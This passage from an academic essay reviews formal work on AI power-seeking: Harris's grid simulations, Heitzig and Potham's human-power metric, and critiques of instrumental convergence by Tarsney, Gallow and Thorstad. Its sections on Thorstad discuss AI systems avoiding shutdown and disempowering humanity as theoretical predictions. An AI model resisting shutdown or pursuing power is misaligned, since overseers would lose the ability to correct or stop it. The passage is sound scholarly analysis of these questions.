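Harris measured the power of two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other an AI, that moved around the same grid. The human agent first learned to reach its goals alone. The AI agent then learned the best response to the human agent's habits, which stayed fixed. On a grid of nine squares, agents with identical goals always had equal power. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their powers was about −0.5, so a position that was good for one tended to be bad for the other, even though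 neither could block the other's way. On a more complicated grid, the effect was stronger when the two were forbidden to share a square.

In these experiments, the AI adapts and the human doesn't. That human agent is more like an owner who approves every list without reading it than one who revises her requests after every result.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure with a different purpose. They want AI systems to increase people's power, so they need a number for each person. For person $h$ in state $s$, it is

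$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they had it. Someone who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits of power. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 gives extra weight to reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

In calculating these probabilities, Heitzig and Potham assume that a person acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect calculation, and may have wrong beliefs about other people. The owner had 2 bits of power when she could choose among four plans. If she can now only accept or reject one proposal, she has at most 1 bit, and less if she rarely reads it. Applying the same formula to the whole firm, with its sixteen possible plans, would give 4 bits.

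Heitzig and Potham then combine people's scores by adding up $-2^{-W_h}$ for everyone, which penalises inequality. Suppose an acquisition would raise the owner from 2 bits to 10 and reduce a competitor from 1 bit to none. The total would fall from −0.75 to about −1.001, and no larger gain to the owner could compensate for taking away the competitor's last choice between two options. An AI system with this objective would have a reason not to help with the acquisition, whereas one that maximised the power of the owner and itself as a unit might well go ahead.

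None of these measures treats a person and an AI system as one agent. Stavrianos and Harris calculate power separately for each agent, and Heitzig and Potham calculate it for each human.

### How much the theorems predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general argument that does not assume a Markov decision process or rewards that add up over time. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and cares only about the final outcome. It maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random. He assumes only that their distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

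A position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. If one position offers everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it. Sometimes one position improves on another's lotteries in every direction, as money might if it raised the chance of success at anything the agent tried. In that case, the agent chooses the better position with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

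Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what his agent will tend to do in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes prefers the first position, because it can rule out the bad one instead of facing a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing which type of agent is more common, we can't say which position agents will usually choose.

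Tarsney thinks the results are more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents would find that power tempting. The results may be much less informative in a world like the kitchen-equipment firm's, with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet life.

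His argument depends on the same agent making the later choices with the same utilities. That is why a larger set of lotteries is never worse for that agent. A partner who votes for expansion and then has no say in what the firm becomes might have been better off with the smaller set.

In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can have more without others having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with whatever any of the others suggested. Each has absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, if the planning run follows the owner's every instruction and she approves its every list, both she and anyone who secretly controls the run have power over the same purchases. Adding up the members' powers would count those purchases twice.

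Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical about convergence. He also gives an agent random desires and asks which choices would usually be rational. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping one's desires unchanged, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and thinks the biases he does find lend at best weak support to Bostrom's warnings of catastrophe.

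Two of these biases can conflict. Gallow explained in a discussion of his draft that an early move that opens up more choices is part of more of the available plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion. A small calculation, which is not Gallow's, shows how chance can count against an option. Suppose an agent can have one of two certain outcomes or toss a coin between two others, and the values of all four are random as before. If the three options were equally likely to be best, the coin toss would be best 8 times in 24. It is best only 7 times in 24, because averaging two values makes an extremely good result less likely.

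Gallow's reasoning concerns one agent with standard expected utility. In a group, each member is uncertain what the others will choose later, so the bias against chance might make members reluctant to create options that someone else will choose between. Gallow doesn't discuss that case.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. Turner and colleagues' clearest conclusion is that agents will avoid shutdown. Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that any system would try. An agent that keeps its options open may be doing so to benefit people or save whales. This objection applies whether the agent is one machine or a whole firm, because it concerns how far an agent would go for power.

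Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from rearranged values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements favour a crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. An agent's likely values depend on how it acquires them. The owner's come from her upbringing and business experience, and an AI model's come from training. In a firm whose planning run has drifted from profit to sales, the bookkeeping also shaped the goal. Nobody deliberately gave the firm that goal, so its members' good character is weaker evidence about what the firm will do than Thorstad's good character is about what he will do.

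Thorstad's other example is a proposed cure for shutdown avoidance. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent could move freely around Dreamland but never leave it. If the network were large enough, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there. If this seems absurd, it is presumably because a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on counting them.

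The owner's retirement raises the same difficulty, because counting five ways to spend it was enough to make closing the firm the more likely choice. Sailing and politics are different lives to her, whereas counting one flock of sheep is much like counting another. But if we listed sailing to Greece and sailing to Norway as separate outcomes, closing would become even more likely, though nothing about her or the firm would have changed.
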